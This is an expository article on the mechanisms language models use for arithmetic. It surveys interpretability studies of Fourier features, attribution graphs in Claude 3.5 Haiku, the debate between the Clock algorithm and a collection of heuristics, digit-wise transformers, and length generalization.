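The numbers 95 and 195 have the same positions on the circles of the Clock algorithm, so a model that adds this way also needs information about the size of the answer. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found that different parts of GPT-2-XL, a model with 48 layers and about 1.5 billion parameters, partly specialise in size and remainders. They first trained the model further on 27,400 sums, worded in ways such as "Put together 15 and 93". They used numbers only up to 260 so that every answer took one token. The model then got 99.74% of unseen sums right.

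### Low and high frequencies in GPT-2-XL

Zhou and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts the residual stream after an intermediate layer into scores for every token, as if that layer were the last. Between layers 20 and 30, the number with the highest score was rarely the right answer but was often within 10 of it.

They also converted the output of each MLP and each attention layer separately into scores for the possible answers. For 15 + 93 = 108, the MLP in layer 33 raised the scores of all even numbers. The attention heads in layer 40 gave higher scores to numbers that have the same remainders as 108 when divided by 5 and 10. Most MLPs also gave higher scores to numbers close to 108.

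The scores for the numbers from 0 to 520 can be broken down into waves, where wave k has period 520/k. Zhou and colleagues called a wave high-frequency if k was at least 50, a period of 10.4 or less. The strongest high-frequency waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. At whole numbers, a wave of period 2.5 repeats every five numbers, so its value, like that of a wave of period 5, depends only on the remainder after dividing by 5. Together, these high-frequency waves determine the last digit. The low-frequency waves rise and fall slowly, so they can raise the scores of all the numbers near the answer. The MLPs had strong waves of both kinds, whereas the attention layers had only strong high-frequency waves.

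The researchers then filtered out one kind of wave at a time. They replaced each output with the closest activation that contributed nothing to the scores at the chosen frequencies. The table shows the model's accuracy afterwards.

| Frequencies removed | From attention only | From MLPs only | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99.12% | 35.89% | 5.94% |
| High | 78.36% | 98.10% | 27.08% |

The errors changed as expected. Without the MLPs' low frequencies, the wrong answers were off by multiples of 10, such as 10, 50 or 100, so the last digit was still right. Without the attention layers' high frequencies, every error was smaller than 6.

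MLPs and attention divide the work more clearly for size than for remainders. Removing low frequencies from attention does almost no harm, but the two kinds of layer share the high frequencies, since removing them from both does far more damage than removing them from either one. Zhou and colleagues conclude that attention layers primarily perform the modular addition. However, filtering can identify which outputs contain the remainder but not which layers computed it. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark found late attention heads that pass on a sum computed by earlier MLPs, and such heads would produce the same result here.

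### Pretrained embeddings in an untrained model

The high-frequency waves seem to come from pretraining on general text. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on the same sums from random starting weights, it reached only 94.44% accuracy, and neither its embeddings nor its scores had periodic peaks. Its answers were always within 2 of the correct one, so it had learned to estimate size closely but not to compute the last digit separately.

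The smallest GPT-2 model, with 124 million parameters, did much worse when trained from a random start, reaching 53.95% accuracy. The researchers then gave it the pretrained version's token embeddings, kept them fixed, and again started all other layers from random values. It then learned much faster and reached 100% accuracy in all five training runs.

This shows that the pretrained embeddings contain something very useful for addition. They reflect the order and size of numbers as well as remainders, and a model starting from random embeddings has to learn all of this from 27,400 sums. Removing only the periodic part of the pretrained embeddings would have isolated the contribution of remainders.

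### How to draw an attribution graph

Zhou and colleagues separated size from remainders across whole layers. Researchers at Anthropic used attribution graphs to follow both through a single sum. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku and to 18L, a small research model with 18 layers. A neuron often responds to several unrelated things, probably because models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so the researchers did not trace individual neurons.

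The first step is to train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLPs. It has far more units than the MLPs have neurons, and a penalty during training keeps most of them at zero on any given token. These units are the features of the graph. In symbols:

a(l) = JumpReLU( E(l) × x(l) )

ŷ(l) = Σ over l′ ≤ l of D(l′→l) × a(l′)

Here x(l) is the residual stream at layer l, a(l) holds the values of that layer's features, and ŷ(l) approximates the MLP's output. E and D are learned weights. JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. "Cross-layer" means a feature reads from one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later ones. Models often amplify the same information over several layers, and this design lets a single feature represent all of those steps. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30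 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model that only approximates the real one, so the researchers build a local version for each prompt. They fix the attention patterns (which positions each head reads from, and how strongly) and the scaling factors applied between layers at their values from the real model's run, and add the transcoder's errors back as constants. The local version then gives exactly the same output as the real model on that prompt. Because the construction guarantees this match, it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

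With these parts fixed, the effect of one active feature on another is a simple product:

edge from s to t = (value of s) × (weight from s to t)

The graph has a node for each active feature, each token of the prompt, each error term and each likely output. The weights of the edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold. Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges.

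To make the graph readable, an algorithm estimates each node's direct and indirect influence on the output and prunes the weakest nodes and edges. With the usual settings, this removes about 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. The researchers then label the remaining features by hand and group similar ones.

The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the real one. To test it, the researchers change a group of features in the real model, usually to the negative of their normal values, and observe the effects on later features and the answer. The attention patterns stay fixed in these tests too. The method forces the direct effects of a change to match the graph up to a chosen layer, so the evidence for the graph comes from the effects on later features and the answer.

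### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=". Haiku answers prompts of this form correctly for all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. To find out what each feature does, they recorded its value at the equals sign for every pair and plotted the values on a square grid, with one number along each side. A feature that responds to sums near 92 appears as a diagonal band, while a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 appears as regularly spaced dots.

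In the graph for 36 + 59, features at the two numbers' tokens represent their last digits, the numbers themselves and their approximate sizes. From there, the information follows three paths:

- In the low-precision path, features such as "add something near 57" feed a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which in turn feeds one for "the sum is near 92".
- A medium-precision path narrows down the size of the sum further.
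- In the last-digit path, "add something ending in 9" feeds a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", which feeds "the sum ends in 5".

The size estimate and the last digit then combine into a feature for sums ending in 95, and finally into the answer. Almost no features represent the whole answer until the last layers.

Lookup-table features, such as "6 plus 9", fire for a combination of properties of the two numbers and work like entries in the addition table that children memorise. 18L has the same families of features, but they are less precise, and its accuracy is slightly lower, at 98.6%.

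### How close the estimate must be

Suppose the true sum is s and the model estimates its size as s + e. The numbers with the right last digit are s, s ± 10, s ± 20 and so on. When |e| < 10, the estimate is |e| away from s and 10 − |e| away from the nearest wrong candidate. Choosing the closest candidate therefore gives the right answer only if |e| < 5.

For 36 + 59, the estimate of 92 is 3 too low, but 95 is still the closest number ending in 5, since 85 is 7 away. With an estimate of 89, 85 would be closest and the answer would be ten too low.

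This condition also shows that finer information about size replaces the carried 1. The tens digits, 3 and 5, only place the sum between 80 and 98, a range that contains both 85 and 95. To choose between them, the model needs the size pathway to represent that 36 is well into the thirties and that 59 is almost 60.

If the last digit is right but the size estimate is slightly too far off, the answer would be wrong by exactly ten, a common error in language models. When Zhou and colleagues gave pretrained models worked examples instead of further training, 93% of GPT-J's errors and 73% of those of Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, were multiples of 10. Without examples, the share was 87% for Google's PaLM 2 and 100% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These errors alone can't identify the method a model uses, because a person who forgets to carry is also off by ten.

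### Why one step is not enough

It might seem simpler for a model to have a feature that detects "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. Ameisen and colleagues show that a feature with a single weighted sum as its input can't do this. Such a feature receives one contribution from each number, so its input for a + b has the form

f(a, b) = u(a) + v(b)

up to a constant. The contributions can be regrouped as follows:

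f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = u(1) + v(4) + u(2) + v(3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

The feature's inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both of those inputs are above its threshold, so it must also be active for 1 + 3, which is 4, or for 2 + 4, which is 6. In general, a feature that is active for x + y and z + w must also be active for x + w or z + y. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint.

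A lookup-table feature satisfies the constraint. Suppose u(a) is 1 when a ends in 6, v(b) is 1 when b ends in 9, each is 0 otherwise, and the threshold is 1.5. The feature is then active only when a ends in 6 and b ends in 9. Swapping the second numbers of 36 + 59 and 16 + 29 gives 36 + 29 and 16 + 59, which also meet both conditions.

A feature in a later layer can then detect that the sum ends in 5 by responding to any of the ten pairs of last digits that produce a 5, from 0 + 5 to 9 + 6. The transcoder's weights follow this pattern, connecting features such as "6 plus 9" and "7 plus 8" to features for answers ending in 5.

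The constraint also applies to the lookup features. According to Lindsey and colleagues, the "6 plus 9" feature responds to the two last digits in either order. A feature active for both 6 + 9 and 9 + 6 must also be active for 6 + 6 or 9 + 9, unless the features it reads from already combine the two numbers. Some of this combining probably happens before the lookup.

The constraint doesn't apply to every model. A gated neuron like those in Llama 3.1 8B multiplies two weighted sums. If one is a + b − 4.5 and the other is 5.5 − (a + b), the product is positive only when a and b add up to 5. Transcoder features have only one weighted sum, so a transcoder would need lookup-table features to imitate even this neuron. Finding such features in a transcoder therefore doesn't prove that the original model has a matching intermediate step.

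### Suppressing one pathway at a time

Ameisen and colleagues tested the two kinds of pathway by reversing the sign of features in each. When they suppressed the last-digit feature of either number, the features for "6 plus 9", "ends in 5" and "ends in 95" weakened, while the feature for "near 92" stayed mostly intact. When they suppressed the features for the approximate size of either number, the low-precision lookup and the estimate of the sum weakened, but the last-digit pathway was unaffected.

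Suppressing "ends in 6" also changed Haiku's answer to a confident 98. The model would get 98 if it kept the 9 in the tens place and added the last digit 9 to itself, giving 18. By the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" should give 6 + 6 = 12 and an answer of 92, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such patterns.

The answer 98 also shows that "near 92" is not a literal estimate of 92. If it were, the answer would have been 88, which also ends in 8 and is closer to 92. Other information about size must have kept the answer in the nineties. It could have come from the features in the graphs that respond to a number's first digits rather than its approximate size.

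Suppressing features further along had milder effects. Without the "6 plus 9" feature, the model's predictions spread over about 5 numbers, and they spread more widely without the feature for sums ending in 95. This fits the filtering results for GPT-2-XL, where removing the attention layers' high frequencies also caused small errors.

### The same feature in tables and longer calculations

The "6 plus 9" feature is also active outside written sums. Lindsey and colleagues searched ordinary text for places where it is active and usually found a reason to expect a number ending in 5. In one table of astronomical measurements, each observation lasted 38 or 39 minutes. One began at minute 6, and the feature was active where the model had to predict the end time, minute 45. In a table of business costs, the figures rose by about 9,000 a row, and the feature was active at the step from 26 thousand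 to 35 thousand.

The graph for the citation to volume 36 of *Polymer*, where switching features changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998, contained five features that also appear in simple sums. Two other groups of features supplied information missing from the text, one for journals founded around 1960 and the other for journals founded in years ending in 0. Suppressing the lookup feature had only a weak direct effect on the answer. Most of its influence passed through the features for the sum, as in 36 + 59.

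Haiku also uses its addition features when the sum is only one step in a calculation. For the prompt "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", it correctly gives 27. By default, the features for 4 + 5 push the model to answer 9. When features that respond to the type of expression are also active, the same addition features feed later ones that use 9 as an intermediate result. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model may widely reuse one set of addition features for many purposes, while other features determine what happens to the result.

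### What the model says about its method

Haiku answered 95 in one word just before it told Lindsey and colleagues that it had carried the 1. Their graph for that answer showed the same kinds of features as the graph for the bare sum, so asking the question in words had not made the model switch to the carrying method taught in school.

Its description is partly right. The model combines 6 and 9 using something like a memorised table, but the table gives the last digit, 5, and the graph has no step in which the model carries a 1 to the tens.

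Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learns each ability. It learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, most of which describe people's own methods. It learns to add because training adjusts its weights until the predicted answers are right, which doesn't require its method to match those explanations. The experiment covers one sum and one question, so it doesn't show how often the model describes its own method incorrectly.

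### What the graphs leave out

The transcoder reproduces the MLPs imperfectly. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all of 18L's MLPs with the largest transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of the test prompts. They used only prompts that 18L predicts correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so very easy cases did not inflate the figure. The largest transcoder's average reconstruction error was about 11.5% for 18L and 21.7% for Haiku. The graph represents this error as error nodes, which influence other nodes but are not themselves explained, so a carrying step could in principle be hidden in them.

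The graph holds the attention patterns fixed, so it shows what information the heads bring to the equals sign but not why they read from the positions of 36 and 59. This could matter for addition, because small networks that use the Clock algorithm multiply using attention weights that depend on the input, and a graph with fixed weights would not show that multiplication. For the same reason, we can't tell from the graphs whether attention layers calculate remainders, as Zhou and colleagues propose, or only move remainders calculated elsewhere.

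Ameisen and colleagues also compared how the real model and the local replacement model respond to the same disturbance. One layer later, the changes in the two models pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew over further layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for short chains of cause and effect than for long ones.

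The labels given to features can also be wrong. Judging only from examples of text, the researchers first thought the "6 plus 9" feature represented sums ending in 5. They corrected the mistake using the grid of all 10,000 sums, but few other subjects allow such a complete check. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter.

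### Looking for the pathways in open models

Independent evidence for these pathways has to come from open models. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) trained probes to read each digit of a three-digit sum at every layer. Accuracy for all three digits rose from the middle layers onwards and levelled off after about layer 28. A hundreds-digit probe trained only on addition reached a peak accuracy above 80% on multiplication, and 60% to 70% accuracy on subtraction. These results fit a model that assembles its answer gradually, but probes can't show whether separate pathways produce the digits.

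A more basic concern is that the features might be artifacts of the transcoder. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, avoided this problem by tracing the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B directly. They tested the method on subject-verb agreement, as in "the parents are", and found that about 200 neurons accounted for almost all of the model's preference for the right verb. This circuit was about as small as those built from the features of sparse autoencoders, another kind of trained substitute. They also repeated one of Lindsey and colleagues' cases, in which Haiku finds the capital of the state containing Dallas, and got similar results from neurons in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B.

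*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined addition itself. It searched three openly available transcoders for counterparts to the 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues had identified in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the transcoder features that wrote to the directions holding the answer each corresponded to a single neuron from this set and had a similar pattern on the grid of sums. Only these features had strong effects. Ablating their contributions cut accuracy on sums from 94.3% to 30.6%, close to the effect of setting the neurons themselves to zero. The researchers regard the remaining, weaker features as artefacts of transcoder training.

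This confirms that transcoders can find the parts of an open model that do the adding. It does not fully replicate the pathways in Haiku, since all 28 neurons are in one MLP. Neurons with short periods help determine the last digit, and those with long periods place the sum within a wider range. Fine and coarse information about the sum can therefore come from the same layer in Llama, whereas GPT-2-XL partly splits this work between attention and MLPs.

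## A single algorithm or a collection of heuristics

In both Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, addition depends on many small parts that each handle only some sums. Researchers disagree about how to describe such a system. Kantamneni and Tegmark say that GPT-J runs the Clock algorithm. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied GPT-J and three other models and concluded that all four use a "bag of heuristics".

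### What each description predicts

In this dispute, an algorithm is a single procedure that covers every input in its range. A pocket calculator with an eight-digit display, for example, adds by an algorithm even though it fails on nine-digit numbers. A collection of heuristics is a set of rules that each apply to only some inputs, such as subtractions with results between 150 and 180. Each rule raises the scores of certain answers, and the model gives the answer with the highest total.

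The Clock algorithm and a collection of heuristics both end by adding up scores, so that step alone doesn't distinguish them. In the Clock, every circle contributes to every sum, and the contributions are enough to determine the answer throughout the range. In a collection of heuristics, different rules are active for different sums, and they aren't guaranteed to single out the right answer.

| | One algorithm | A collection of heuristics |
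|---|---|---|
| Errors | Follow from a weakness in the procedure, such as answers exactly ten too high or too low | Depend on which rules cover a sum, so similar sums can fare differently |
| Removing a part | Harms every sum that needs that step | Harms the sums that the rule covers, often only a little, because other rules still apply |
| Unfamiliar numbers | Works up to a limit that the procedure explains | Fails where the rules stop |

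### Sorting neurons into rules

Nikankin and colleagues examined Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J without further training. They used bare prompts such as "226-68=", with numbers up to 300 and all four basic operations. Every number and answer was a single token, and they analysed only prompts the model answered correctly.

The researchers first used activation patching to find the parts of the model that matter for arithmetic. In Llama3-8B, six attention heads were enough for each of addition, subtraction and division, while multiplication needed 20. Three heads served all four operations. One copied the first number to the final token, one the second number and one the operator. A probe could read the answer reliably only at the final token, from layer 16 on, so they looked for the calculation in the MLPs of the later layers.

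To check that they had found enough of the model, they set everything outside the selected parts to its average value and calculated

faithfulness = (S(parts) − S(nothing)) / (S(model) − S(nothing))

Here S is the logit of the right answer divided by the highest logit. A faithfulness of 1 means that the selected parts do as well as the whole model. The selected heads and all the MLPs together had an average faithfulness of 0.96. Faithfulness stayed high when the researchers kept only the 200 most influential neurons in each of the 16 later layers, which is about 1.5% of each layer and 3,200 neurons for each operation. The sets for any two operations overlapped only partly, with an average of 54% of the neurons in either set appearing in both.

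By looking at when these neurons were active, Nikankin and colleagues drew up five types of rule:

- Range rules respond when one of the numbers, or the result, lies in a certain interval.
- Modulo rules respond to a particular remainder.
- Pattern rules respond to written digits, such as a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units place.
- Identical-number rules respond when the two numbers are equal. In subtraction, such a neuron favours 0.
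- Multi-result rules, found only in division, favour two to four unrelated answers.

An automatic procedure then compared each neuron with each rule:

1. Record the neuron's activation for every pair of numbers.
2. If the rule favours particular answers, multiply each activation by the neuron's effect on the score of the right answer.
3. Count the pairs that the rule covers, and call this number k.
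4. Take the k pairs with the highest values. If the rule covers at least 60% of them, assign the neuron to it.

The procedure matched 91% of the neurons to at least one rule, and many to several. For modulo rules, the researchers tested remainders on division by 3 and 7, among other divisors, but left out 12, 14 and everything from 16 up because no neuron matched them. Some neurons presumably matched 3 and 7, although a 60% overlap is a loose fit.

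### Removing the rules

Nikankin and colleagues then tested whether the rules matter. For each rule, they set all its neurons to zero and gave the model 100 prompts that the rule covers and 100 that it doesn't, all of which the model had answered correctly before. Accuracy on the covered prompts fell by an average of 29 points from about 95%, a larger drop than on the others.

For each prompt, the researchers also removed neurons whose rules apply to it, and compared the effect with removing the same number of neurons whose rules don't apply. Accuracy fell much further in the first case in all four models, most clearly in the two Llama models. The researchers could therefore use the numbers in a sum to predict which neurons it depends on.

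Llama3-8B's errors were harder to fit to this account. In a sample of 50 prompts it answered correctly and 50 it answered incorrectly, the incorrect ones had more matching neurons, although they should have had fewer if the rules left gaps. Those neurons' combined contribution to the right answer's score was slightly lower on the incorrect prompts, so the rules were present but too weak.

Nikankin and colleagues traced how the rules develop using saved copies of Pythia-6.9B from training step 23,000, when it first added reasonably well, to step 143,000. Neurons took on their final rules gradually. At each stage, the neurons that kept the same rule to the end accounted for an average of 79% of the rule neurons' total contribution. Removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage. The rules therefore do not seem to have replaced an earlier method. But a model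 could also build a Clock a few neurons at a time, so gradual growth does not favour either description.

### The case for the Clock

A list of rules can describe almost any network, but the helix hypothesis is compact and could have been proved wrong. Patching and ablation experiments on GPT-J both supported it. When Kantamneni and Tegmark broke down the inputs of GPT-J's neurons into waves, the most common periods across values of a + b were 2, 5, 10 and 100, the same periods they had already used for single numbers. The Clock account explains this match, while a collection of unrelated rules would not predict it.

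The sorting procedure also can't distinguish a rule from a piece of a Clock. Suppose a neuron's activation for a sum s is cos(36° × (s − 5)), a smooth wave on the circle of period 10. It is highest for sums ending in 5, slightly lower for those ending in 4 or 6, and lowest for those ending in 0. The rule "the result ends in 5" covers about a tenth of all pairs, and its overlap with the pairs that have the highest activations is 100%, so the procedure would label the wave as a rule about one digit. Removing the neuron would also do the most harm to sums ending in or near 5, so knock-out tests would give the results expected from the rule.

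Two neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found in layer 31 of Llama3-8B show where the Clock account works and where it falls short. The ten number tokens that one neuron raises most all end in 63 or 64, including 63, 163, 263, 363, 663 and 963. They list this neuron under "tens digit 6" and "ends in 64", but a peak on the circle of period 100 would produce the same pattern.

The other neuron raises the number tokens 250 to 259 more than any others. A circle whose period divides 100 would raise 150 to 159 and 350 to 359 just as much. Adding the helix's straight line would favour either the highest or the lowest of these groups, not the middle one. Neurons like this need something beyond the nine basis functions, such as a wave with a much longer period or a feature for numbers that begin with 25.

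The two teams also tested GPT-J under different conditions. Kantamneni and Tegmark used numbers up to 99 and added instructions to the prompt because these raised accuracy, which reached 80.5%. Nikankin and colleagues used numbers up to 300 and no instructions, and GPT-J answered only 23% of their addition prompts correctly. GPT-J represents three-digit numbers differently from two-digit ones, so a method that works well up to 99 may account for much less of what the model does with larger numbers.

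### High-precision and low-precision clocks

Ameisen and colleagues offer a way to combine the two accounts. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, they found features much like the rules of Nikankin and colleagues, such as features for approximate size that directly raise the scores of answers in the right range. They describe the model's method as several heuristics rather than one coherent procedure.

They also interpret the same features as high-precision and low-precision versions of the Clock. Features for the last digit serve the same function as the short-period circles, and features such as "the sum is near 92" serve the same function as a long-period wave. Some of the features resemble the neurons that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted with waves.

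The match is incomplete. Some of the important features respond to numbers or sums that begin with certain digits, such as 9 or 95, and Ameisen and colleagues say that these have no Fourier description. Strictly, a long enough sum of waves can reproduce any set of scores for the numbers 0 to 999, but a few waves of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 can't reproduce these features. On the circle of period 100, 90 to 99 lie in the same places as 190 to 199, but only the first group begins with 9. The numbers up to 999 that begin with 9 are 9, 90 to 99 and 900 to 999, a set defined by how people write numbers.

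Ameisen and colleagues take these features as a sign that the helix only approximates the model's full representation. They also found a feature that favours "simple" numbers, such as small ones, multiples of 100 and a few others like 360. This feature is a heuristic in the everyday sense, since it favours plausible answers whatever the sum. But they warn that their method may not split the calculation in the simplest way, and that some of the less important periodic features could be by-products of the method.

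### Facts or the word "algorithm"

Both groups agree that a small share of the neurons in the later MLPs produces most of the answer, and that many of those neurons respond periodically. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that the Clock may be one of several methods, and that models of other sizes may learn different ones. Nikankin and colleagues accept that Fourier features are part of the mechanism, but not all of it.

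For numbers up to 99, the remaining dispute is mostly about terminology. A group of neurons can together rotate a circle even though each one is active for only some sums. The same neurons can therefore be accurately described as partial rules when examined individually and as a rotation when their outputs are combined.

It is still unclear how much the model's answer depends on features outside the circles, such as the neuron for 250 to 259, which seem to matter more for three-digit numbers. It is also unclear whether the neurons for each period cover the whole circle evenly. If they do, the model has a procedure that works for every remainder, but if coverage is weaker in places, its accuracy should depend on where a sum falls on the circle. In Llama 3.1 8B, the groups of neurons that Feucht and colleagues found point roughly at the right remainder. This is some evidence for even coverage,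 but it comes from one layer of one model.

### Networks that add digit by digit

Researchers can follow a procedure closely in small transformers trained only on addition. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, trained a one-layer network with three attention heads on five-digit sums. Each input and output digit was a separate token, so the network had direct access to each column of the sum. It trained on 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible sums and answered new ones well, so it had not simply memorised its training examples.

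Like a language model, the network writes the highest digit of its answer first, so it can't work from right to left as people do. It treats each digit of the answer separately. For a middle digit, the three heads supply the following information:

- One head adds the two digits in that column and ignores any carry.
- Another reports whether the column to its right produces a carry, adds up to exactly 9, or does neither.
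- The remaining head reports whether the column two places to the right produces a carry.

The three heads' outputs have 10, 3 and 2 possible values, giving 60 combinations. Quirke and Barez think the MLP stores the right digit for each combination, although they did not test this directly. They did confirm the role of the first head. Replacing its output with an average raised the error measure for sums without carries from 0.05 to 3.7, while doing the same to either of the other heads raised it only to 0.08.

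Under this account, the network should fail when a digit depends on a carry from more than two columns away, because each digit's calculation reaches back only two columns. It can add 45 + 55 = 100, where the hundreds digit depends on a carry from the units. It misses the carry in 445 + 555 = 1000, where the thousands digit depends on a carry that passes from the units through the tens and hundreds. Quirke and Barez predicted this weakness from their analysis and then confirmed it. Such errors are typical of an algorithm with a fixed limit, and a person could list in advance the sums the network will get wrong.

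Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, removed the weakness with a second layer and training data with extra examples of long carries. The new network sorts every column into one of three cases: a certain carry, a possible carry because the digits add up to 9, or no carry. It combines these cases before it writes the first digit. Its accuracy was 99.9999%, compared with about 99% for the one-layer network. Seven networks, trained on five-, six- or ten-digit addition, all used this procedure.

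Even these networks seem to add using small memorised tables, as Haiku does when it combines 6 and 9. But their tables are part of a procedure that covers every column, so the whole is an algorithm. The comparison with language models is limited because these networks read one digit at a time and had no other task to learn. Nikankin and colleagues note that their own conclusion might not hold for language models that read single digits.

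### Numbers longer than any in training

Each of Quirke and colleagues' networks learned to add numbers of a fixed length. A person who can add ten-digit numbers can add eleven-digit ones, because the rule is the same. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, tested whether language models can likewise extend addition to longer numbers.

Barman and colleagues start from an argument by the philosopher Saul Kripke. A person who has only ever added numbers below 57 is asked for 68 + 57. Their past answers all fit addition, which gives 125, but they also fit an invented operation, "quus", which gives the sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. The past answers therefore cannot show which rule the person was following. Barman and colleagues conclude that a high score on a fixed set of sums does not show that a model has learned addition.

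One study trained several pretrained models further on 50,000 sums of numbers up to a maximum length, then tested them on 2,000 sums at each of several ranges of length. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right. The study compared plain training on text with a method that added an encoding of each number's value to its tokens. The encoding combined the number's approximate size with circular features whose periods are powers of ten. The method also trained the model to represent properties such as digits and carries.

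| Model and longest numbers in training | Training | Familiar lengths | One or two digits longer | Three or four digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, 15 digits | Plain | 94.44% | 0.10% | 0.00% |
| | Number features | 97.69% | 26.65% | 0.10% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 20 digits | Plain | 76.12% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| | Number features | 98.50% | 73.40% | 10.35% |
| | Digit-column positions | 91.80% | 72.85% | 34.20% |
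| Lucie-7B, 30 digits | Plain | 98.60% | 13.60% | 2.29% |
| | Number features | 99.11% | 33.55% | 8.18% |

Barman and colleagues then probed Llama-3.2-1B for remainders of the sum, at the point where the model is about to answer.

| Remainder of a + b | Guessing | Plain training | Number features |
|---|---|---|---|
| mod 2 | 50% | 62.5% | 100% |
| mod 5 | 20% | 25.4% | 95.8% |
| mod 10 | 10% | 12.7% | 84.8% |
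| mod 100 | 1% | 1.4% | 9.6% |

The extra training made the last digit of the sum easy to read, but the model still got almost every sum wrong when the numbers were three or four digits longer than those in training. Making remainders such as the last digit easy to read is therefore not enough for a model to extend the rule to longer numbers.

The experiment is weaker evidence about how the model adds. The probes used numbers from 0 to 999, but the model failed on numbers of 16 to 19 digits, so it may not have represented the remainders in the cases that failed. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that their probes do not distinguish a failure to represent long numbers from a failure to apply the rule. The Clock account concerns numbers that fit in one token and does not cover how a model combines several tokens. A model using a collection of heuristics would be expected to collapse in this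 way, but so would one using a digit-by-digit procedure tied to the digit positions seen in training.

Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on the longest sums rose to 34.20% when the researchers gave it an explicit marker for each digit's column but no information about carrying. This was more than three times its accuracy with number features. Much of the failure may therefore lie in lining up the digits, before any adding takes place.

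The plain Llama model answered 94.44% of familiar sums correctly, although the probe could barely decode the sum's last digit. About half of the sums used for the probe have answers of up to three digits. The model writes each of these answers as one token, so it must determine the last digit by the time it produces that token. If it gets these short sums right, it must represent the digit in a form or at a layer that the probe missed.

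Barman and colleagues also gave models the rule. The prompt described how to add the last digits, record the carry and repeat, and asked them to write out every step. Each model received 100 sums at each length. Accuracy fell from 90% with five-digit numbers to 39% with 35-digit numbers for Qwen3-32B, and from 82% to 0% for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Qwen3 ran with its thinking mode turned off, so its figures may understate what it can do.

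Even the correct answers usually did not come from the rule. Only 24 of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct five-digit sums came with correct steps. Across all lengths, it wrote the right carry in 49.4% of steps, about as often as if it had always written the same carry. For 55900 + 40560, its written steps led to 100000, but it gave the correct answer, 96460.

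## What a quick guess about an uncomputed fact requires

For some questions about numbers, the best answer a model can give in a single forward pass is a probability. For example, checking whether 999,991 is prime by trial division could take up to 168 steps, one for each prime below 1,000. A model could still make a good guess from information about the number's size and remainders.

### Uncertainty about facts that arithmetic settles

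Bloom and Demski, in *Logical Uncertainty*, describe this kind of uncertainty as uncertainty about computations. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, explain it with a computer whose program we know. We may be unsure of the output because the input came from a coin toss we didn't see, and thinking won't tell us how the coin landed. We may also be unsure because we haven't worked out what the program does. If it reports whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, we can find the answer by thinking alone.

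Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about the result of a computation. It requires that if A implies B, B is at least as probable as A. Let B be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If B is true, it follows from the rules of arithmetic, so 1 + 1 = 2 implies it, and anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must also be certain of B. If B is false, the same argument applies to its denial. The theory therefore gives every provable statement of arithmetic a probability of 1, and giving B a probability of 10% breaks its rules.

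The statistician I. J. Good recognised the problem in 1950. Later writers, including the philosopher Ian Hacking in 1967, proposed relaxing the requirement until the reasoner has proved that A implies B. Garrabrant and colleagues object that this doesn't determine what probability to give B before the proof.

Their own proposal treats probabilities as prices. A share in a claim pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10%. Traders buy and sell at the reasoner's prices while a slow process proves theorems. The reasoner meets the standard if no trading strategy computable in polynomial time (roughly, without an explosion in running time) earns unlimited profit at limited risk. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm can meet this standard. They also say the algorithm is impractical, because it uses resources inefficiently and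 its guarantees hold only in the long run. The theory therefore doesn't determine how good a guess about 999,991 should be after a fixed amount of work, but it helps define a good guess.

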